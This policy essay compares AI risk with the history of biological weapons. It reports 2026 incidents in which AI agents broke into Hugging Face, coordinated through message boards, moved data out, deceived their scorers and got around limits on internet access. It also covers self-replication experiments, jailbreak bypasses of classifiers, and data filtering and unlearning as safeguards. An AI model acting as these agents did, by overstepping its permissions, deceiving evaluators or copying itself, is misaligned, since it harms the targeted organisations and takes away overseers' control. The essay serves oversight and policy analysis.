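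Barriers also depend on people acting when an alarm goes off. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff linked it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

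### Interrupting the spread

Health officials can often stop an outbreak by finding cases, tracing their contacts and isolating them. After the photographer in Birmingham fell ill, officials traced and monitored hundreds of people. The only other person who caught the disease was her mother, who survived. Epidemiologists can plan this work because a disease tends to spread by the same routes, at a rate they can estimate.

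Ideas spread among OpenAI's agents in a somewhat similar way. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had. The share of board users taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent after one agent demonstrated a way to get data out of Hugging Face. Keeping agents from communicating would be a kind of quarantine, but OpenAI had already destroyed one message board on 6 July, and the agents had others running two days later. Some also passed files through outside services.

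Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including those that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. An epidemic can burn out when it runs short of people to infect, but this attack ended when the agents lost their computing power and their access. Both are therefore better points of control than the rate at which agents recruit one another, provided that somebody responsible controls the hardware.

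Self-replication could remove that condition, because an agent that copied itself to other people's computers would no longer need its developer's. AISI has tested some of the abilities this requires, including obtaining money and computing power, copying a model onto new hardware and keeping it running there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates on 11 such tasks of less than 5 per cent for the best model of early 2023 and more than 60 per cent for two models of summer 2025. The models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps.

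These figures measure performance on separate parts of replication. AISI used simulated versions of outside services where it could. It treats failure as better evidence than success, because a model that cannot do the parts probably cannot do the whole task. If replication took four independent steps and a model succeeded at each 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, but those models are now more than a year old.

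Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (May 2026) reports that agents broke into vulnerable computers on a network and started working copies of a model there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but both were copying Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than their own weights. Two versions of Qwen did copy themselves, the larger in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts and the smaller in 33 per cent.

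A copy could then attack another computer, so the reproduction number, R, applies here too. At a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy would have to attack three vulnerable computers on average to replace itself, giving an R of 1. For a virus, R depends mostly on the disease and on how people live, but a copy of an agent could raise its R by making more attempts or picking easier targets. However, each target also needs a chip powerful enough to run the model, and most computers do not have one.

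Models of contagion may help to estimate how far self-copying AI could spread, but they would be less reliable than for a disease. Self-copying AI would also be harder to stop than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. As Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains, shutting down one infected computer is not enough once working copies exist elsewhere. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* are more worried about criminals who use agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. In those attacks, people would again make some of the decisions, and the law can punish them.

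### "It was only a test"

A skeptic could object that the July incidents happened under artificial conditions. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. To measure the models' full ability, it had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its commercial products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure dropped by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments.

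AISI had turned the filters off too. It had not told the agents which actions on the internet were forbidden, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable within the rules. AISI does not know how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents treated their targets as part of a fictional exercise.

These are good reasons not to treat the July figures as a forecast for ordinary customers, but they are weaker evidence that developers can contain their own agents. Developers turn filters off to find out what a model can do, so similar conditions will arise with future models. Faulty tasks will also recur, since OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. Some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to finish the task properly.

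OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own preliminary experiments on one benchmark. As a crude illustration, the same reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent found both the passwords and the first way into Hugging Face's systems for all the others.

The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. This is unlikely, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before anyone had told it which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and AISI is a government body whose own security team discovered its incident. One of the METR investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". That seems a fair judgement of how AI companies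 run their laboratories. Although smallpox escaped in Birmingham under conditions that hardly anyone meets in daily life, the escape was a good reason to change the rules for laboratories.

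## Military disuse and strategic value

Skeptics often argue that states gave up biological weapons because they had little use for them, whereas AI is valuable to armed forces and to business. They conclude that the renunciation of biological weapons is no precedent for restraint in AI.

This argument assumes that the low military value of biological weapons caused the restraint and did not merely accompany it, and that the AI systems anyone would ask governments or companies to give up are valuable to them. The first assumption is largely right but incomplete. The second is right for AI as a whole but doubtful for systems that their owners cannot control.

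### Nixon's decision

The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, before any treaty obliged it to. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort when President Nixon stopped it.

Political pressure prompted the review that led Nixon to end the US biological weapons programme. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Tucker's history of the decision emphasises television reports in early 1969 that drew public attention to chemical and biological weapons. The first document in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) is a memorandum of 30 April 1969 in which Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for an immediate review because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's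 national security adviser, ordered the review on 28 May.

That summer, the president's science advisers recommended that the country renounce all offensive biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Officials conducting the wider review found that these weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. On 25 November, Nixon renounced the weapons, citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

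Nixon also had a better deterrent in nuclear weapons. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, later recalled asking him whether the country should keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that he would never use them and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

The armed services had shown little interest in biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on arms control, says in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that the Army's developers had great trouble finding a service willing to buy what they made. Commanders want to know what a weapon will do before they plan an operation around it, and they mostly didn't know what biological weapons would do.

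But Meselson's own case against the weapons was that they could give other countries a cheap strategic weapon, not that they were useless. When he visited the Army's biological laboratories in 1963, he asked a colonel why the country made these agents, and the colonel said they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had an interest in keeping strategic weapons expensive. If it developed a cheap one, others would follow. When Kissinger, a friend from Harvard, joined the White House, Meselson sent him papers on the subject.

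Nixon treated chemical weapons differently, and the comparison supports the view that military value mattered most. On the day he gave up biological weapons, he renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, which left the armed forces with a stock for retaliation. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) first instructs officials to stop speaking of "chemical and biological warfare" as a single thing. The Geneva Protocol condemns gas and germs together, so revulsion alone doesn't explain why he kept one and gave up the other. The summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that the National Security Council's meeting a week before the announcement was mainly about chemical warfare, including whether the Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, the agents American forces were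 actually using.

Nixon's decision on toxins three months later fits this account less well. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, but chemists can make some too, so officials disagreed about whether the renunciation covered them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep toxins, Laird wanted to allow those that chemists made, and the State Department wanted to give them all up. In a letter to Kissinger accompanying his paper *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) wrote that the country would lose "nothing of important value" by treating toxins as biological weapons.

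Kissinger later told Meselson that only one section had mattered to Nixon, the one on the president's authority and credibility. It borrowed a newspaper editorial's question about how the president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. If Kissinger was right, Nixon gave up toxins to avoid looking inconsistent. Kissinger also remarked that hardly anyone cared about toxins, which made the choice easy. Meselson told this story at 94, in an interview in which he muddled some dates, so it is weaker evidence than the documents of the time.

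The US renunciation did not lead the Soviet Union to give up its own programme. Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins in breach of Nixon's order, and Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. A rival may not believe that a country has given up a weapon, even when the weapon is worth little to that country.

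### Few programmes, and most of them small

One government's decision could be an exception, but *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) reviewed the whole record since 1900 and found that only about two dozen countries had ever organised a biological weapons programme. Seven countries had one between the world wars, and the number of active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the means for large-scale attacks.

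Few of these programmes began with a clear military purpose. In several countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, influential scientists pressed for them with only vague ideas of how an army would use the results. In some cases, the search for a military rationale began only after the programme existed. After the Second World War, most programmes belonged to intelligence and security services interested in assassination rather than warfare.

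Cross and Carus argue that low utility explains state restraint better than norms do. Only Japan, in its war against China, has used biological weapons on a large scale, and smaller uses achieved little or nothing. If the weapons had been useful, they reason, somebody would have used them more. They also point out that the number of programmes has not risen in recent years, even though the norm against biological weapons has arguably come under strain. This suggests that the norm was not what kept the number down.

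Disuse does not prove that a weapon has little value. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet the states that own them value them more than any other weapon. Cross and Carus would answer that nuclear weapons are useful without being fired because they deter, whereas biological weapons cannot deter because their owners keep them secret.

The peak of ten programmes came after the BWC took effect in 1975, so the treaty did not bring an immediate decline. But if biological weapons were always of little use, that can't by itself explain why the number fell afterwards. Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to changes of regime. They also admit that in most cases nobody knows exactly why a government started its programme, so their ranking of utility above norms is a judgement about decisions made in secret.

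### Utility or taboo

Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London, gives more weight to a taboo, a norm so strong that people are repelled by the act it forbids. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, she argues that policymakers have largely ignored this revulsion and should write it more explicitly into the rules against biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth also think that states want to ban a weapon partly because it seems horrible, but they think its military value matters more.

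The best evidence for a taboo against biological weapons is that governments that break it hide their programmes. Only the United States and Egypt ever acknowledged a biological capability while they had one. Cross and Carus accept that this secrecy shows the influence of norms, since a government that saw nothing wrong with the weapons would have less reason to conceal them.

That concession matters more than they acknowledge. They say that biological weapons cannot deter because a government would have to announce that it has them, and no government can do so without breaking a nearly universal treaty and a widely accepted norm. If so, the norm is part of the reason the weapons have low utility. A weapon can be effective at harming its targets and still have little utility for a government once it has considered the political consequences, which the treaty and the general abhorrence make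 worse.

A government's reasoning might look roughly like this:

net utility = military benefit + deterrent benefit − risk to its own side − political cost if others find out

The norm against biological weapons raises the political cost of having them. It also removes almost all of their deterrent value, because it forces owners to keep them secret. The biology of the agents limits their military benefit and puts the owner's own side at risk, and would do so even if nobody disapproved of the weapons. Because the norm itself reduces the weapons' utility, the two are not separate explanations for restraint, and it is more useful to ask how large each benefit and cost was. For the United States in 1969, the military benefit seems to have been small even before anyone considered the political cost.

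The Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades, is a problem for both explanations. If biological weapons are useless, the programme was a huge waste, and if a taboo restrains governments, it failed to restrain one that had helped write the treaty. Cross and Carus attribute the large programmes mainly to internal politics, bureaucracy and fear of rivals. They also note that so little evidence of a Soviet doctrine survives that the military may never have worked out how to use the weapons on a battlefield. The Soviet leadership may have overestimated them. In any case, decision-makers act on the value they believe the weapons have, and they can disagree about that value for decades.

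Some governments have used toxins to assassinate opponents because poisonings are hard to trace and easy to deny. The taboo covers these killings too, but it restrains governments less when the weapon is useful to them. On balance, the sceptics' first premise holds. Low military value made biological weapons easy to give up, and the norm then helped keep that value low.

### What AI is worth to its owners

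The first evidence of AI's value is revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales projected over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). By late September 2026 it was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) gives a similar figure for Anthropic at the end of July, citing a single unnamed source. The argument would hold even if both of these numbers were off by a good deal.

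Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, with much of it going to the data centres and chips that AI needs (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). No biological weapons programme ever attracted resources on anything like this scale.

Spending reflects what investors expect, and they may be wrong. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37 per cent of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. But the premise is about what owners believe they would lose by holding back, and the people approving these budgets evidently believe they would lose a lot.

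Military demand for AI is real but much smaller than commercial investment. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $800 million would be about a thousandth of what four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Biological weapons depended entirely on governments, so when a government lost interest, the work stopped. Companies would keep building frontier models even if every army renounced them, and an army that changed its mind could buy the latest version.

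The United States and China both treat AI as a source of military power. Since October 2022 America has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly to slow China's military modernisation. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was approaching. President Trump vowed on 29 September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. James Lewis, who writes on technology policy for CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks that China's government worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. He adds that China might enter talks mainly to slow American progress. Americans who suspect this will find it harder to accept limits, whatever China intends.

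Lewis also says AI is "not a weapon", because it improves existing weapons and may help to create new ones. This makes the second premise less sweeping than it sounds. A government deciding whether to limit one use of AI has to weigh the value of that use, which may be low even though AI as a whole is very valuable. Using AI to design biological weapons is an example. Lewis thinks AI makes sophisticated biological weapons easier to design but no easier to use, and Cross and Carus find that decades of progress in biology have not led more states to start programmes. If they are right, states still have the old reasons to refrain from this use of AI. Those reasons apply much less to a small group that wants to cause mass death, because it does not need a weapon it can aim.

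### Keeping strategic weapons expensive

Meselson's 1963 argument might apply to AI, even though the argument that biological weapons have little military value does not. He claimed that a powerful country should not want a cheap strategic weapon to exist, because the better the weapon works, the more that country stands to lose when others get it.

The United States and China have both spent heavily on armed forces that few other countries can match. If AI allowed a small state or a criminal group to shut down a power grid or design a dangerous pathogen, that advantage would be worth less. Both governments therefore have a selfish reason to keep such abilities from becoming easy to acquire, and it doesn't depend on trust or public opinion of AI.

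Meselson's argument led to a complete renunciation in 1969 because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. Neither the United States nor China has a substitute for AI. They are more likely to try to keep its abilities for themselves while denying them to others, and countries without frontier models would probably object. The two governments also do not act as if they fully share an interest in denying these abilities to others, since Chinese companies continue to publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Meselson's argument is therefore more useful against misuse by small groups than against an arms race.

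### Systems that their owners cannot control

The second premise has a more serious problem. The AI counterpart of a biological weapon may be a system that its owner cannot control, rather than AI as a whole. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, two bioethicists at Rutgers University, argue in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection that the most transmissible engineered pathogens are useless for both attack and deterrence because nobody could control where they spread. A company has equally little use for an AI agent that may ignore its instructions.

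On this view, the condition that made restraint easy in 1969 also holds for the AI systems that matter most for loss of control, so their owners would hold them back out of self-interest. Events in the second half of 2026 provide a first test of this idea.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful actions, for the latest models it was preparing to release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

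On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) links this wider pause to the chatbot incident, while *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) links it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites.

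OpenAI shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company had planned to release it to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do.

These decisions support the objection up to a point. No law required them, and they delayed the company and presumably reduced its revenue in a very competitive market. The best example is the shelved release. The company kept a powerful model from customers, reportedly because the model had failed to stay within its authority and the company could not rely on it.

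Fear of losing control may not have been the only motive. A US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack before the September pause, and federal regulators were examining the leading AI companies. OpenAI had reason to look careful, much as Laird had reason in 1969 to preempt public criticism. We can't tell from outside how much each motive contributed.

OpenAI's restraint was also much narrower than Nixon's. Nixon ended a programme and had its stocks destroyed, while OpenAI kept its models and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Its rivals carried on, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*).

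Further work doesn't make a contagious pathogen easier to control, so a general who distrusts it today has little reason to keep it. AI developers, however, regard an unreliable model as an engineering problem. If they solve it, they will own something extremely valuable, and if a rival solves it first, they may lose their business. An AI system they can't control may therefore be of little use now but still well worth developing, which gives them a reason to delay using it but hardly any reason to abandon it.

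### Why owners may misjudge control

Self-interest protects people from a dangerous technology only if its owners recognise that they cannot control it. This was fairly easy to recognise with germs, because everyone knew from long experience of epidemics that a disease could infect either side's army. Even the governments that worked on contagious agents could hardly have believed that they could control an organism after releasing it.

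A good record can hide an AI agent's rare failures. The agent usually does what people ask, so an owner who sees it complete thousands of tasks reasonably comes to trust it. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in one task out of 10,000. A developer that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give it a million tasks, they should expect about 100 failures.

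Real tests may be even less informative, because an AI agent can try to deceive whoever scores them, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

Competition makes it more likely that a mistaken safety judgement leads to the release of an uncontrollable system. Suppose five developers each build a similar uncontrollable system, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. In practice, developers use similar methods and would often make the same mistake, which makes it less likely that at least one errs but more likely that all do. A developer that expects a rival to release its system also has a motive to interpret doubtful results generously.

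Several governments could have misjudged biological weapons too, but in the United States people other than the developers judged them. The Army's laboratories developed the weapons, the services declined to buy them, and the science advisers who recommended ending the programme did not depend on it for their careers. In AI, the company that builds a model usually decides whether it is under control, and earns the revenue if it decides that it is.

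Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a partial remedy in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Evaluators with full access could do some of what Nixon's science advisers did. But those advisers reported to a president who could end the programme and had very little to lose by ending it. The evaluators' findings would go to companies with a great deal to lose, unless a government also had the power to act on them.

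## Separating the hazard from the product

The usual proposal for AI companies is that they remove or withhold dangerous capabilities and keep selling the rest. Hardly anyone asks them to give up AI as Nixon gave up biological weapons. Biology seems to offer a precedent, since governments banned a weapon and the drug industry kept growing. Whether that precedent applies to AI depends on separability, which is how far people can remove or withhold a hazardous capability without damaging the useful product.

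A rule can separate a hazard from a product by purpose, allowing a substance for medicine but forbidding it for weapons. It can separate them by object, requiring people to give up one particular thing, such as a listed pathogen or a collection of training data, while keeping the rest. It can also separate them by access, leaving the dangerous thing in existence but letting only approved people use it. All of these can fail. People lie about their purposes, someone can recreate an object that others gave up, and an approved user may turn out untrustworthy.

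To judge an attempt at separation, we need to know how much of the hazard it removes, how much of the product it removes as well, and how hard it would be for someone to put the hazard back.

### A rule about purpose

Article I of the BWC bans microbes, other biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", when their types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". A second clause bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. This purpose-based definition is known as the general-purpose criterion. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding call it future-proof. For instance, a pathogen designed by an AI system is still a biological agent, so the same words cover it.

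Botulinum toxin is a poison that doctors inject in tiny amounts to treat muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. A list of banned substances would either outlaw the medicine or leave the poison legal. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention instead lets a manufacturer hold as much as its medical business requires, and a far larger stock would break the treaty.

The drug industry could accept Article I because it forbids nothing a drug company wants to sell and needs no amendment when someone invents a medicine. The 2001 negotiations failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, but those disputes were about letting inspectors into factories, which Article I does not require.

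The drawback is that an accuser has to show what someone else intends. Bijl and colleagues regard this as the treaty's critical weakness. They propose grading laboratories on a four-tier scale, using signs an outsider can observe, such as unexplained quantities in storage, missing safety plans or a refusal to accept audits. They admit that this could make it harder to tell a careless laboratory from a hostile one.

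A rule about purpose is easy to write for AI misuse. A law can forbid using any model to develop a biological weapon, and it won't go out of date as a compute threshold will. But Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention relies on quantity as evidence of purpose, and a model's weights offer no such evidence, because the same copy can serve a hospital or a terrorist equally well. A user's requests may reveal a purpose, but the developer can see them only if the model is closed.

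A rule about purpose also does not address loss of control. In July, OpenAI was testing its own models, a purpose any such rule would allow.

### What biotechnology can do without

Most profitable biotechnology does not need the most dangerous agents. Companies make insulin in harmless laboratory strains of bacteria and yeast, and they grow many of the best-selling antibody drugs in hamster cells. After smallpox was eradicated, governments destroyed or handed over their samples of the virus, and since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held any. The drug industry lost almost nothing as a result, because even the smallpox vaccine uses a different, milder virus.

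The United States has recently tried a similar separation in research. Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new or stronger abilities, and a few of them could make a dangerous pathogen worse. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government prohibited federal support for a defined class of this research and set up risk-based oversight for other work in the life sciences. The ban applies only to federally funded research, but it rests on the assumption that officials can prohibit a narrow set of experiments without impeding the rest of biology.

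Mirror life is the best recent example of scientists giving up a hazard before it exists. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, so it could cause dangerous infections or spread through ecosystems. Nobody has made one, but Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that it may become possible within decades.

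In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to fund the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards a mirror cell. The group did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which show promise as drugs because they are more stable and provoke weaker immune reactions.

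At follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed where work towards mirror life should stop. One difficult case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins. It could make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror organism. Although the drugs themselves are easy to separate from mirror bacteria, some of the tools for making the drugs could also help make the bacteria.

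Restraint required little sacrifice because nobody had a mirror bacterium to sell and no army wanted one. An AI developer could likewise decline to build a kind of system that does not yet exist. But a chemist working on a mirror drug will not produce a mirror bacterium by accident, whereas a developer that trains a model to write software may find that the model can also break into computers. AI developers often discover a hazard only after they have a product that contains it.

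### Vaccines and defensive research

In biology, too, the hazard is sometimes hard to separate from the product. Some vaccine research requires the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. In *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, Patrick and Barton (2024) describe a 2016 accident at Washington University, where a graduate student working alone in a high-containment laboratory pricked her finger during research on a vaccine against a mosquito-borne virus. She fell ill a few days later and reported the accident only after doctors had diagnosed her. Patrick and Barton also note that gain-of-function work can help scientists understand drug resistance and prepare for pandemics, so banning it would mean losing some public health benefits.

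Defensive military research is harder still, because a government that wants to protect its troops has to study what might be used against them. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called the work defensive, but critics answered that Article I allows agents for protective purposes and makes no such exception for weapons. A foreign government that learned of the project would have had trouble telling which side was right.

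In these cases, governments control access to biological agents instead, by licensing laboratories, vetting staff and limiting how much of an agent a laboratory may hold. The same problem arises in AI safety tests, such as those OpenAI and AISI ran in July with the filters off.

### Filtering what a model learns

AI developers can try to separate the hazard from the product at several stages, starting with the choice of training data. If the data leaves out a dangerous subject, the model may never learn it.

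In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They drew up a list of terms from papers on hazardous biology. In the strictest version, they dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8 to 10 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

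The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of test of hazardous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge with further training, called fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of it on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier protections had withstood.

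However, a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone places in its context window. And 300 million tokens is not a lot. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think assembling good data would be harder, since the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

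Filtering appears to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping biology. They filtered out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, to keep more of the useful training text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The model filtered by words and phrases scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. However, medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model.

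Specialised biological models are a closer test. They learn from protein or gene sequences, and many developers publish the weights. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known models, left large groups of viruses or viral proteins out of the training data. To measure the effect of such exclusions, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral data.

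One task was to predict the effects of mutations. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only about 36 per cent as much on viral proteins. Filtering therefore selectively limited improvement on viral proteins, though a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss.

Reversing the filtering also cost little, since fine-tuning on the missing data brought the largest model back to the level of the unfiltered one for less than $80 in computing. By the usual rule of thumb for training costs, the fine-tuning took at most about 0.4 per cent of the compute used to train the model. If the same fraction held for a model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, reversal would cost roughly $1.4 million at the same prices. That might stop a lone individual but not a government.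 This is a crude extrapolation from a small model of a different kind, and none of these tests measures the ability to cause harm.

The experiment does support controls on data. Filtering mostly affected the virus families the researchers removed, so the models had not inferred the missing material from related viruses. If dangerous data were hard to obtain, the gap left by filtering would be harder to fill. But much of the relevant data is already public, and governments cannot recall it, just as developers cannot recall published weights.

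### Unlearning, refusal and classifiers

Unlearning alters a finished model so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, one unlearning method did about as well as filtering on ordinary tests. But the protection soon wore off when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. A business adapting the model could therefore remove the safeguard without meaning to. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can sometimes detect hazardous information inside a model even when its answers suggest that the information has gone.

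Unlearning may still be useful alongside filtering. It made filtered models worse at using hazardous text that someone supplied, which filtering alone could not do. No combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in place. Users keep finding prompts that get around this training, and fine-tuning can undo it. Refusal training also makes little sense for a protein model, which receives a biological sequence rather than a request and has no information about what the user wants.

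Classifiers are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. A developer can improve them without retraining the model. But they protect only closed models, because anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it relied on classifiers to detect risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats all the safeguards. Soon afterwards, a narrower bypass led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the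 bypass in over 99 per cent of cases. Long testing can show that a safeguard is hard to beat, but outsiders will keep testing it after release.

### One model in two forms

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. The hazard remains in the weights, and Anthropic separates it from the general product by restricting access.

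Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains why the company thought the split was necessary. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The model was better at hacking than any Anthropic had previously released.

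Vetted access has benefits. Jacobs writes in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that users of an earlier version reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. By June, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries belonged to the programme, which still leaves out nearly everyone with a computer to defend. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security that an ability only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle for the industry".

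The safeguards inconvenience the general public by blocking some of their requests. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Most of the requests they catch are probably harmless. If 4 per cent of sessions trigger a classifier and one session in 10,000 is malicious, then 399 of every 400 flagged sessions are harmless, even if the classifier catches every malicious one. Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says it will still block some benign uses out of caution.

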